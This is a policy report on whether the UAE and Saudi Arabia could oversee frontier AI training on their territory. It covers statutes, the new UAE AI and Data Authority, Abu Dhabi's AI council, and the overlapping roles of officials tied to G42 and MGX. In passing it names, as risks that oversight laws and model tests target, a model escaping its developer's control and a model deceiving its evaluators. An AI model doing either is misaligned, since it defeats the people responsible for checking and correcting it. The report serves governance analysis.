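# AI governance institutions and regulatory capacity of the UAE and Saudi Arabia

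## What overseeing frontier AI requires, and how the two states are governed

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, neighbouring monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula, have put oil income into artificial intelligence (AI) for most of a decade. The UAE named a minister for AI in 2017, and Saudi Arabia founded a national authority for data and AI in 2019. For much of that time, neither country had much computing power to regulate. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) cites a trade association's count of about one gigawatt of data-centre capacity built or under construction across the six Gulf monarchies at the end of 2024, most of it for ordinary cloud services.

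In 2025 Abu Dhabi, the richest of the UAE's seven emirates, announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus that the local company G42 and American partners would build, and Saudi Arabia launched HUMAIN, an AI company under its sovereign wealth fund. Both projects depend on advanced American chips, which need export licences from Washington. In 2026 Iran struck American-operated data centres in the region during its war with the United States and Israel, though Alexander still expects the Gulf states to stay prominent in AI. If even part of the two governments' plans goes ahead, companies will be able to train and run some of the world's most capable AI systems there. Whether any public body in either country could check what those companies do depends more on staff, law and politics than on chips.

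### Frontier AI, oversight and four tests

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which developers train with very large amounts of computing power. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and it lasts weeks or months on thousands of chips. California law sets its threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations, which a cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would reach in about 29 days. The run produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights, which the developer can copy to a data centre in another country. A government that hosts a training run therefore has the work physically on its territory for weeks or months, and has much less control over the model afterwards.

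Oversight is the power and ability to learn what a developer is doing, test its models, and order changes or a halt. A public body needs four things for this, and outsiders can look for a sign of each.

A regulator of frontier AI first needs technical staff, because officials who cannot test a model have to take the developer's word for what it can do. One that has this capacity employs its own evaluators. It also needs legal authority in the form of a statute that covers private developers, since national strategies and ethics guidelines do not bind companies. It is independent if its leaders do not own or run the firms they supervise. Its willingness to act is the hardest to observe, because rulers can give a regulator every formal power and still make it understood that certain companies are off limits. The best available sign is a record of acting against a favoured firm.

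Some of these signs are stronger than others. A missing statute is close to conclusive, because officials cannot enforce a duty that no law imposes. A missing enforcement record proves less, because a body founded last year may not have had a case yet.

### What other governments have adopted

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, is the most useful comparison because it is short and its duties are specific. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI legislation, reproduces the text. The law covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers whose group revenue exceeds $500 million a year must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides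 that a model is dangerous, what it does in response, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights.

The law targets catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Such an incident could occur, for example, if a model helped someone create weapons of mass destruction or escaped its developer's control. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries, every three months by default, of the risks from models they use only internally. This last duty is the most relevant to the Gulf, because a model being trained on a remote campus is not yet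 on sale.

New York and Illinois have built on California's law. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The required frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its main novelty, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), is that developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and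 audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). As of December 2026, only California's law is in operation.

Federal law could still override all three state laws. President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force against burdensome state AI laws, but in June 2026 AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* found no indication that the White House had taken any state to court. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override the state laws, place a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models, a power none of the three states has.

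The European Union's AI Act is broader. Since August 2025 companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating models itself, requiring companies to restrict or withdraw them, and imposing fines.

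Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, employs specialists who test frontier models, often before release. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute but gave it no statutory powers, so it depends on developers agreeing to give it access.

Most of these arrangements provide only part of what full oversight requires. The American state laws give officials information but do not provide for them to test a model or stop a training run, and the Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows its own policies, not whether its model is safe. Britain has people who can test models, but they lack legal power. Only the EU combines information, testing and orders in one statute. A Gulf state could therefore come close to current American practice with a short reporting law and a competent office to read the reports.

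Copying SB 53 word for word would leave a gap, however. The law applies to whoever trains the model, and a company that only owns the data center and rents out the chips does not count as a frontier developer. This matters less in California, which can enforce the law against the developers directly. In the UAE and Saudi Arabia, many of the tenants will be American companies with their headquarters and most of their staff elsewhere, so a local law would also need to cover data center operators, for example by requiring them to report very large training runs.

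### How the UAE makes law

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own hereditary ruler. Its 1971 constitution, available in English as *The Constitution of The United Arab Emirates* on the government's UAE Legislation portal, lists the federation's powers and leaves everything else to the emirates. Article 120 reserves some matters entirely to the federation, including foreign affairs, defence, security against internal and external threats, and telephone and wireless services. Article 121 adds fields in which only the federation can legislate, including company law, the main civil, commercial and criminal codes, and the regulation of financial free zones. Neither article lists AI, so a federal AI law would have to rest on a related listed power, most plausibly security, telecommunications or commercial law.

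The rulers of the UAE's seven emirates form the Federal Supreme Council, the country's highest authority. Each ruler has one vote, but substantive decisions need five votes, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai, so either emirate can block any federal law. The council elects the President from its members. Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, the ruler of Abu Dhabi, is President, and the ruler of Dubai is Vice President and Prime Minister.

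An ordinary federal law starts as a draft in the Cabinet, which submits it to the Federal National Council, a body of 40 members. The National Council may approve, amend or reject the draft, but its role is in effect advisory. Under Article 110, if the National Council rejects the draft, or if the President or the Supreme Council does not accept its changes, the President may still issue the law once the Supreme Council has ratified it. The National Council can also question ministers, and it can debate public affairs unless the Cabinet notifies it that a debate would harm the country's high interests.

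When the Supreme Council is in recess and the matter is urgent, the President and the Cabinet can also legislate faster by issuing a decree with the force of law. They must submit it to the Supreme Council within a week, and the National Council is told at its next meeting. Many important UAE statutes are decree-laws, including the Personal Data Protection Law of 2021. This speed is useful for regulating a fast-moving technology, but it also means that nobody outside a small circle has to see or agree to a rule before it becomes binding.

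Article 62 bears directly on independence because it forbids the Prime Minister, the deputy prime ministers and ministers to engage in any commercial or financial activity while in office. It covers only those offices, so it does not apply to the post of national security adviser. That post is held by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the President's brother and the central figure in Emirati AI. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, documents that he also chairs G42 and heads MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company.

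The emirates mainly control land and energy. Article 23 makes each emirate's natural resources its public property, so Abu Dhabi owns the gas beneath it. Article 120 lists "electricity services" as a federal matter, but in practice Abu Dhabi and Dubai run their own power systems, and the federal utility serves the smaller northern emirates. The authority that allots the site and power supply for a data centre needing hundreds of megawatts can therefore veto the project, even without an AI statute granting that power.

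Both levels of government have jurisdiction over a data centre near Abu Dhabi. The emirate provides the land, permits and energy, and it can pass its own AI laws where no federal law prevents it. It created an AI council by emirate law in January 2024. The federation governs the site's telecommunications and security. Federal criminal law applies there, as does federal commercial law, except in the financial free zones of Dubai and Abu Dhabi, which have their own commercial law. If a federal law and an emirate law conflict, Article 151 voids the emirate's law to the extent of the conflict, and the Federal Supreme Court settles disputes. Legally, the federation could therefore impose frontier AI rules on the Abu Dhabi campus. But the Supreme Council could not ratify those rules without Abu Dhabi's vote, and the President who would sign them is Abu Dhabi's ruler. The legal division between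 federation and emirate helps identify which office would supervise the campus, but it offers little protection if Abu Dhabi's leadership decides against supervision.

### How Saudi Arabia makes law

Saudi Arabia is a unitary state. The Basic Law of Governance of 1992 serves as its constitution, although the law's first article names the Quran and the tradition of the Prophet as the constitution. Article 44, in the English text published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists judicial, executive and regulatory authorities and makes the king the point of reference for all three. The king appoints and dismisses ministers. The state owns natural wealth above and below ground, so no province has a claim to its resources like Abu Dhabi's claim to its gas.

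Saudi rules take several legal forms, which affect the strength of a regulator's legal basis. A royal order comes from the king himself and needs no prior debate in any council. King Salman used one to found the data and AI authority, SDAIA, in 2019. A royal decree normally enacts a statute after the Council of Ministers and the Shura Council have considered it, as with the Personal Data Protection Law of 2021. Resolutions of the Council of Ministers rank below both and often set out an agency's structure and tasks. Imposing a duty on private AI developers, with penalties for breaking it, would ordinarily require a royal decree.

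*The Council of Ministers Law*, as published by the Saudi Ministry of Foreign Affairs, makes the Council of Ministers, or cabinet, the ultimate executive authority. The council can create public institutions and form committees to investigate government agencies, but its resolutions become final only when the king approves them. Ministers may not engage in commercial enterprises or accept a seat on any firm's board, which seems even stricter than the Emirati rule. Practice is looser at state-owned firms. Finance minister Mohammed Al-Jadaan, for example, has sat on the board of Saudi Aramco, the national oil company.

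The Shura Council reviews draft laws and the annual reports of ministries. The king appoints all 150 members, up from 60 under the original law. Ten members together may propose a law, but the proposal goes to the king. If the council wants to question an official or see a government document, its chairman has to ask the prime minister. If the Shura Council and the Council of Ministers disagree, the king decides as he sees fit under Article 17 of the *Majlis Ash-Shura Law* (1992, Saudi Ministry of Foreign Affairs translation). A report on AI incidents would be useful to a Shura committee, but the committee could not compel anyone to write one.

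An appointment in September 2022 showed how little these texts constrain the ruler. Article 56 of the Basic Law makes the king prime minister, but King Salman gave the post to his son, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. The royal order, which Mansoor (2022) reproduces in *Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman named Prime Minister*, declared the appointment an exception to Article 56. The BBC's *Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman named prime minister* reports that an official described the change as in line with duties the king had already delegated, and that the crown prince was by then supervising the main executive bodies daily. He also chairs the Public Investment Fund, which owns HUMAIN. Since a royal order can set aside an article of the Basic Law, one could also exempt a company from an AI statute just as quickly.

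A data centre near Riyadh falls under the national government alone. The king appoints the governors of the kingdom's thirteen provinces, and no province can make law, so a project there faces no second legislature and no rival owner of land or gas. The kingdom has not settled which national agency would supervise the data centre. SDAIA, the communications regulator and the cybersecurity authority each have a plausible claim, and all ultimately answer to the king and the crown prince.

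## The UAE's AI minister and the federal AI and Data Authority

The UAE's federal government began working on AI in 2017, when it appointed Omar Sultan Al Olama as the world's first Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence and launched a strategy that runs to 2031. In 2020 it set up a ministry for AI, the digital economy and remote work, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Al Olama is still the minister.

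The strategy is mainly an economic plan. *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives the strategy's target as AED 335 billion (about $91 billion) in additional growth. The Cabinet formed the UAE Council for Artificial Intelligence to carry out the strategy. According to the UAE Government's website, the council oversees the integration of AI into government departments and education, proposes policies for an "AI-friendly ecosystem", and encourages research and partnerships with companies. Its oversight role is to make sure that ministries use AI, and none of these tasks would let it inspect a developer. Even the "AI and coding licence", which Dubai's financial free zone launched with the minister's office, is an incentive to relocate. Companies that hold one can work in the zone's Innovation Hub and obtain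 Golden Visas for their employees.

### The Emirates Data Office and the UAE PDPL

The federation came closer to creating a technology regulator in September 2021, when it issued two decree-laws on personal data. Decree-Law 45, the Personal Data Protection Law (UAE PDPL), gives people rights over their data, such as access and erasure, and requires companies to keep the data secure and report breaches. Decree-Law 44 created the Emirates Data Office to supervise compliance.

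On paper, the office had much of what a regulator needs. UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree by Law No. (44) of 2021* (2021) gives it legal personality, financial and administrative independence, and an annual budget. Its director general could hire staff. The office could receive complaints and investigate whether organisations were following federal data protection law. It had to keep their submissions confidential, which would also matter to an AI developer handing over trade secrets. Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026), a guide for foreign companies, adds that the office can audit and fine companies. The telecoms regulator was to provide administrative support for the first two years.

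Yet the office never became fully operational, according to Morgan Lewis. The UAE PDPL is in force, but it depends on implementing regulations that the government was supposed to issue within six months, or by about March 2022. Most of the law's 31 articles refer to those regulations for further detail, according to BSA Law's *Data Protection in the UAE* (2024). The regulations are meant to specify, for example, when a company may process someone's data and how it must report a breach. The government had not published them by January 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in UAE*, or by that November, according to Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026). In June 2026, Morgan Lewis found that they were still unpublished and that no authority had a clear mandate to supervise private companies.

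It is unclear whether this has changed since June. A guide by the law firm ATB Legal, online in August 2026, describes the regulations as repeatedly delayed and their status as "reported inconsistently". Even if the government has since issued them, enforcement is unlikely to have started. The Law Reporters' *Guarding Your Digital Footprint* explains that Article 29 gives organisations six months to comply from the day the regulations are issued. If they were issued the day after Morgan Lewis published its briefing, companies would not face penalties until mid-December 2026. The government has almost certainly not fined a private company under the law, more than five years after it was signed.

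A federal AI law would probably have the same structure as the data protection law, with a short decree-law, a new office, and most of the detail left to later regulations. Data protection was also the easier task, because the drafters could borrow from European law and the data commissioners in the Dubai and Abu Dhabi financial free zones already issue decisions and sanctions under their own rules. A frontier AI regulator would have far fewer examples to follow.

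The UAE PDPL shows that a federal technology law can be in force for years without anyone enforcing it, so the date of a statute is little evidence of whether companies have to obey it. But the government may have given privacy a low priority, and it could move faster on AI, which its rulers and Washington both treat as strategic.

### The Authority's mandate

On 14 June 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the Prime Minister and ruler of Dubai, announced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority. It takes over the functions of the AI minister's office, the digital government arm of the telecoms regulator, and the Emirates Data Office. Al Olama chairs the authority, which reports directly to the Cabinet. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority* sets out the authority's functions. The table below compares them with what oversight of a private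 training run would need.

| Function in the announcement | Bearing on a private training run |
|---|---|
| Unify national priorities for a digital government that uses agentic AI | None |
| Propose policies, legislation and strategies | Indirect: it could draft a frontier AI law for others to adopt |
| Align federal and local digital projects | Indirect: a channel to Abu Dhabi's government, with no stated power over companies |
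| Lead the national AI strategy and increase the digital economy's contribution to GDP | None, and a reason to favour more investment |
| Manage government data and run national data platforms | None |
| Oversee the design and delivery of digital services | None |
| Set standards and guidelines for data and AI management, and ensure compliance across federal entities | None as worded, because private developers are not federal entities |
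| Build national capabilities through research, development and technical advice | Possible: it could hire people able to test models |
| Build international partnerships | Possible: it could arrange joint testing with foreign institutes |
| Support cybersecurity and government information security | Slight: the security of model weights might fall under it |

The seventh row is the closest the announcement comes to regulation. "Federal entities" covers ministries and federal agencies, but not the government of Abu Dhabi, G42, or an American developer renting chips from G42. The Authority could publish a standard for testing powerful models that ministries would have to follow, but a company training such a model could treat it as advice.

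The old Data Office's powers might reach a little further. If the Authority has inherited them, and if the missing regulations are issued, it could investigate whether a developer's training data included personal information that the UAE PDPL protects. This would give officials a reason to ask about a training run, but would not entitle them to find out whether the resulting model could help someone build a weapon, or to stop the run if it could. The announced mandate would not require companies to tell the Authority when they begin a large training run.

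MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority* describes a "dual mandate" of speeding up adoption and building safeguards. It says the Authority will need to develop standards, including ones for model auditing, bias testing and escalation procedures for high-impact decisions. These would be sensible for a government that is handing work to AI systems, but they are the magazine's expectations, and the official list of functions includes none of them.

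The authority's boundaries with other regulators are also unsettled. The telecoms regulator has lost its digital government arm but still regulates telecoms, and Morgan Lewis could not tell which of the two bodies would now oversee connected devices. A data centre would raise a similar question, since its network connections are a telecoms matter and the personal data it stores is a data protection one.

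### No founding law, budget or penalties in public

The announcement cites no decree-law and gives no budget, staff numbers or schedule of penalties. None of these appears to have become public by early December 2026, almost six months later. A founding law may exist but be unpublished, or officials may still be drafting one. Some legal instrument seems necessary, because a decree-law created the Data Office, and abolishing the office or transferring its powers would ordinarily require a law of the same rank.

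The UAE government's legislation portal includes the decree-laws for the Data Office and the National Media Authority. The media law, UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree by Law of 2025* (2025), empowers that authority to register and accredit media professionals and foreign correspondents, including those working in free zones. The federal government can therefore explicitly give an agency legal power over private individuals throughout the country. Until a comparable text for the AI and Data Authority appears, the press announcement is the best guide to its powers, and a company could reasonably refuse an order based only on that announcement.

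The Authority's budget is also unclear. The UAE Ministry of Finance's *قانون اتحادي رقم 1 لسنة 2026 في شأن ربط الميزانية العامة للاتحاد* (2026) estimates federal revenue for 2026 at AED 92.4 billion. This budget law dates from March 2026 at the latest, three months before the government announced the Authority, so the Authority has presumably relied in its first months on money meant for the three older bodies, or on a later transfer that the government has not publicised. The 2027 budget will be the first real chance to see how much the government intends to spend on it.

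### Half of government on agentic AI by 2028

The Authority's main work so far is a programme to move 50% of federal sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, a target the Cabinet set in April 2026. Agentic AI systems carry out a series of steps on their own, such as checking a tax return and opening an inquiry. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president and the President's brother, oversees the programme. He also chairs a committee of ministers that the government renamed the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, also in April 2026.

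In May the government introduced the programme's first agents, for tax auditing, procurement, customer service and technical support, The National reported. In June it gave every federal entity 90 days to choose, design and begin introducing its own agentic service, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE creates Federal Authority to lead AI, data & digital government*. In September the Cabinet launched an AI system for its own deliberations. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes 32 specialised AI advisers that analyse the policies and legislation brought before ministers and recommend what to do. A draft law on frontier AI would presumably go through the same system.

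On 25 November 2026 the Cabinet approved a full strategy for agentic AI in government, together with FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. *محمد بن راشد* (2026), a report in the newspaper Al Bayan, quotes the Prime Minister describing the platform as unified, secure and sovereign infrastructure. According to Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* (2026), the strategy aims to cut the time government operations take by at least half, improve the quality and accuracy of their output by 90%, and keep at least 90% of the government's agentic systems on secure government infrastructure. None of these targets requires independent testing of the models or a system for reporting serious incidents.

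FedAI also makes the government a large customer of companies that a frontier AI regulator might have to supervise. FedAI's first 17 partners include the Emirati telecoms group e&, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud, according to Wamda's *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026). CairoScene's *UAE Government Announces 17 Partners for Federal Agentic AI Platform* (2026) noted that the government had not released the full list by 29 November. Oracle is also one of the American partners in the Abu Dhabi campus.

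Buying AI on this scale could make it easier or harder for the federal government to oversee its suppliers. It can write conditions into its contracts, such as access to test results or prompt notice of failures, without needing a statute. Contracts would be the quickest way for it to obtain safety information from private developers, although they would cover only the models it buys and only for as long as the developers want its business. But a government that relies on a few suppliers for tax audits and public services will find it hard to take one of them offline.

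### Should one office promote and supervise AI?

Supporters of the merger argue that it ends years of fragmentation. Before June 2026, a company with a question about data or AI could not be sure which federal body was responsible, and the office responsible for data protection barely functioned. Morgan Lewis calls the merger a deliberate effort to settle such questions and thinks the conditions for enforcing the UAE PDPL are now in place for the first time. That seems largely fair. A single body with a minister at its head and direct access to the Cabinet is better placed to finish the regulations than the old office was, and it will be easier to hold accountable if they are not issued.

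The other evidence for consolidation is mostly about adoption. Middle East AI News, a trade publication that uses AI to help write its articles, cites research by the business school INSEAD and the technology group Yango that lists fragmented data and weak coordination between agencies among the five most persistent barriers to using AI in government. A merger may well lower those barriers, but the finding is about how quickly governments can introduce AI, not whether the merged body would restrain a developer.

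A sceptic would expect an office that promotes an industry to be reluctant to slow it down. The Authority has to increase the digital economy's contribution to GDP, and halting a training run at a flagship data centre would work against that goal. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split the agency in 1974 after years of complaints that it was too close to the industry.

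Combining the two roles can work, however. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority both develops and regulates its sector, and in 2019 the data protection commission within it fined the public health group SingHealth and its state-owned technology supplier a total of S$1 million over a data breach. The commission had a complete statute, its own investigators and a practice of publishing its decisions. The AI and Data Authority has none of these so far, which is a more immediate problem than its double role.

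### The Authority against the four tests

The government has not said how many people work for the Authority or what technical skills they have. It plans to train 80,000 federal employees in agentic AI, and Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* divides them into leaders, technical staff, specialists, general staff and trainers. The programme will teach civil servants to use AI tools, which is a different skill from testing whether a new model can plan a cyberattack or deceive its evaluators. Running hundreds of agents should at least teach some officials how such systems fail. The Authority could also set up a testing team within its research and advisory function, but there is no public sign of one yet.

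The Authority can propose laws and hold federal bodies to its standards, but it has no published power over frontier model developers or data centre owners. It is therefore weaker than California's Office of Emergency Services, which at least receives mandatory incident reports.

**Independence.** The constitutional ban on commercial activity applies to Al Olama as a minister, but not to Sheikh Tahnoun at G42. The law gave the Data Office financial and administrative independence, but the announcement contains no such guarantee for the Authority. Under the April framework, the government will judge ministers and heads of agencies partly on how well and how fast they adopt agentic AI. Al Olama is both, so caution could count against him in each role.

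The Authority is too new to have an enforcement record, and the Data Office left none. But the Cabinet has been willing to regulate AI in other areas when it sees a concrete danger to the public. In May 2026 it ordered the drafting of a federal law on AI in health care that will cover licensing, safety standards and legal liability. In September it approved a resolution on inspecting, testing and licensing autonomous vehicles. Federal ministers evidently accept that some AI systems need a permit and an inspection before people rely on them. They do not appear to have proposed anything similar for general-purpose models or the data centres used to train them.

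## Abu Dhabi's AI council, G42 and MGX

The new federal Authority has no published power over the companies building Abu Dhabi's data centres, but the emirate has its own AI body. In January 2024 Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, acting as ruler of Abu Dhabi, issued a law creating the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC) and made his brother Sheikh Tahnoun its chairman. Sheikh Tahnoun also chairs G42, which leads the UAE-US AI Campus, and MGX, which has invested repeatedly in OpenAI. The council is one of the few bodies in the country that would have the political weight to stop a training run on the campus, but doing so would mean stopping G42, whose chairman and chief executive are both council members.

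### What the council can do

The council's job is to develop and implement policies for research, infrastructure and investment in AI and advanced technology, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Law Establishing the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* lists its planning and investment functions in more detail. The council draws up financing and research plans with local and foreign partners, chooses investment priorities, launches projects and develops the digital infrastructure to support them.

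Published descriptions of the law mention no power to inspect a data centre, license a developer or penalise a company. Later announcements do mention regulation. In February 2025, for example, the Abu Dhabi Media Office credited the council with "regulating, implementing, and developing policies and strategies" on AI. But the announcement cites no rule that binds a private company, and the rest of it is about research, investment and Abu Dhabi's global standing.

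The council's best-documented act is helping to create MGX, one of the largest investors in AI. It announced the launch on 11 March 2024, seven weeks after its own founding, with G42 and the sovereign fund Mubadala as founding partners, according to the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The council's mandate includes promoting investment but apparently not restraining it, so it has had less to explain than a regulator normally would after helping to found a major investor in the industry it oversees.

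### From six members to eleven

The council began with six members. Sheikh Tahnoun chaired it, and Crown Prince Khaled bin Mohamed, the President's eldest son, was vice-chairman. The others were Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala; Jassem Al Zaabi, who chairs the emirate's finance department; Faisal Al Bannai of the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC); and Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive.

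The ruler reconstituted the council twice in 2025. The first resolution, which Akin's *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025) dates to 12 February, added the federal ministers of industry and investment and the head of the President's Office for Strategic Affairs. The second, which Sharjah 24 (2025) reported on 23 October, listed Khaldoon Al Mubarak as secretary-general and raised the membership to eleven.

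Middle East AI News' *Two new members added to Abu Dhabi AI and technology council* (2025) names the members added in October as Ahmed Al Kuttab, who chairs the emirate's Department of Government Enablement, and Humaid Abushibs, president of the UAE Accountability Authority, the federal audit body. Abushibs is the only member whose main job is to check on other officials. He could help the council notice misspent money, but auditors are not trained to judge whether an AI model is dangerous.

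The new members have diluted G42's presence on the council. Sheikh Tahnoun, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, Al Zaabi and Peng Xiao, who sit on the boards of both G42 and MGX, made up two-thirds of the original council but are now four of eleven members. Abu Dhabi does not appear to have published rules on how the council votes or on whether members with a financial interest must step aside.

### Who holds which office

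Sheikh Tahnoun chairs and controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. He also oversees a large share of Abu Dhabi's public wealth. In May 2026 he chaired a board meeting of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), according to Sharjah 24's *ADIA's Board of Directors holds its first meeting for 2026* (2026). ADIA is the country's largest sovereign fund, with about $1 trillion.

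He previously also chaired ADQ, a fund that the emirate folded into a newer holding company called L'imad in January 2026, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle*. Crown Prince Khaled chairs L'imad, and Virgin Radio Dubai (2026) lists Khaldoon Al Mubarak and Al Zaabi among its directors. The National (2026) reported that a higher body, the Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs, oversees ADIA, Mubadala, L'imad and the national oil company, but did not list G42 or MGX.

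Mohamed Al Suwaidi, the investment minister and former chief executive of ADQ, moved to the asset manager Lunate. The Circuit's *L’Imad takes over ADQ in shake-up of Abu Dhabi wealth funds* identifies Lunate as a unit of Chimera Investment, which Sheikh Tahnoun controls. The table shows the posts of the six council members with the closest ties to these companies, with the date of the evidence for each.

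| Person | Public office | Company office | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed | National security adviser (September 2026); chairman of ADIA (May 2026) and AIATC (October 2025) | Controls G42 (September 2026) and chairs it (November 2025); chairs MGX (May 2026) | The Straits Times; Sharjah 24; Abu Dhabi Media Office |
| Crown Prince Khaled bin Mohamed | Chairman of Abu Dhabi's Executive Council (May 2026); vice-chairman of AIATC (October 2025) | Chairman of L'imad (January 2026) | Sharjah 24; Abu Dhabi Media Office; Virgin Radio Dubai |
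| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | Secretary-general of AIATC (October 2025) | Chief executive of Mubadala and vice-chairman of MGX (October 2025); director of G42 (November 2025) and L'imad (January 2026) | Middle East AI News; Abu Dhabi Media Office; Virgin Radio Dubai |
| Jassem Al Zaabi | Chairman of Abu Dhabi's finance department; member of AIATC (both October 2025) | Chairman of the telecoms group e& and director of MGX (October 2025); director of G42 (November 2025); chief executive of L'imad (January 2026) | Middle East AI News; Abu Dhabi Media Office; Virgin Radio Dubai |
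| Peng Xiao | Member of AIATC (October 2025) | Chief executive of G42 and director of MGX (October 2025) | Middle East AI News |
| Mohamed Al Suwaidi | UAE investment minister (January 2026); member of AIATC (October 2025) | Executive chairman of Lunate (January 2026) | Semafor; Middle East AI News |

The constitutional ban on ministers doing business is one of the few formal safeguards in Emirati law, and Al Suwaidi's case weakens it. He took over an asset manager while serving as a minister, so either the government reads the ban narrowly or nobody enforces it.

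### G42

G42 is a private company founded in 2018. The size of Sheikh Tahnoun's stake does not appear to be public. Its known outside shareholders are American. The private equity firm Silver Lake invested about $800 million in 2021, and Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in 2024. The Abu Dhabi Media Office named seven directors in its account of the November 2025 meeting, including a senior executive from each investor: Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Silver Lake's Egon Durban. Four of the seven, including the chairman, are members of AIATC.

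The two American directors are the closest thing G42 has to an outside check. Microsoft in particular could lose its licences and much of its reputation if G42 misused American technology. But Microsoft also earns money from G42's growth, so it would be more likely to object to a security breach than to an ambitious training run.

CSIS cites reporting that G42 absorbed much of DarkMatter, a state-controlled surveillance firm that was involved in hacking journalists and activists and dissolved after a scandal in 2019. G42 also had close ties to China. It held shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and in the hardware makers xFusion and Honor, and it used Huawei equipment in its data centres.

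American officials made cutting those ties a condition of access to advanced chips. A G42 representative told CSIS that the company sold the three holdings in November 2023. It also removed Chinese hardware that had cost between $1.7 billion and $2 billion, although much of it had already lost value. Microsoft officials told CSIS that their staff had visited G42's facilities and seen the Huawei machines stripped out and discarded. The evidence that the equipment was removed is fairly good, since Microsoft is a partner with reason to check.

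The evidence for the divestment is weaker. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese investments had gone to Lunate. Sheikh Tahnoun oversees both companies, so the investments stayed under his control. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (June 2026) calls the break with China only partial, because the ByteDance holding stayed within his network and the UAE still works with China on 5G, drones and military technology.

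Khazna owns G42's data centres and is the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE. In 2021 G42 owned 60% of Khazna and e& owned 40%, though the split may have changed since. Members of the AI council now lead both companies, with Al Zaabi chairing e&.

### MGX and its stakes in AI developers

Accounts of who owns MGX differ. The Abu Dhabi Media Office calls it a "UAE national company", and Phenomenal World describes it as predominantly state-owned. *American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Democratic minority on the US Senate's banking committee, says that Sheikh Tahnoun owns it. None of them gives a breakdown of the shares. State ownership fits the official record better, since Mubadala is a founding partner, but Sheikh Tahnoun chairs the board either way.

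MGX's best-documented holding in a frontier developer is in OpenAI, whose $6.6 billion funding round it joined in October 2024. Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026), which carries the state news agency's text, reports that MGX co-led OpenAI's latest round of $122 billion and that this was its fifth follow-on investment. According to Phenomenal World, MGX also helped fund Elon Musk's xAI, including in a $20 billion round that closed in January 2026, shortly before xAI merged with SpaceX. Mubadala, which Khaldoon Al Mubarak runs, bought much of the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX's stake in Anthropic.

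MGX now manages more outside money. Nagraj (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*, reported that MGX's first fund had attracted institutional and private investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. These investors will expect the fund's managers to protect its returns.

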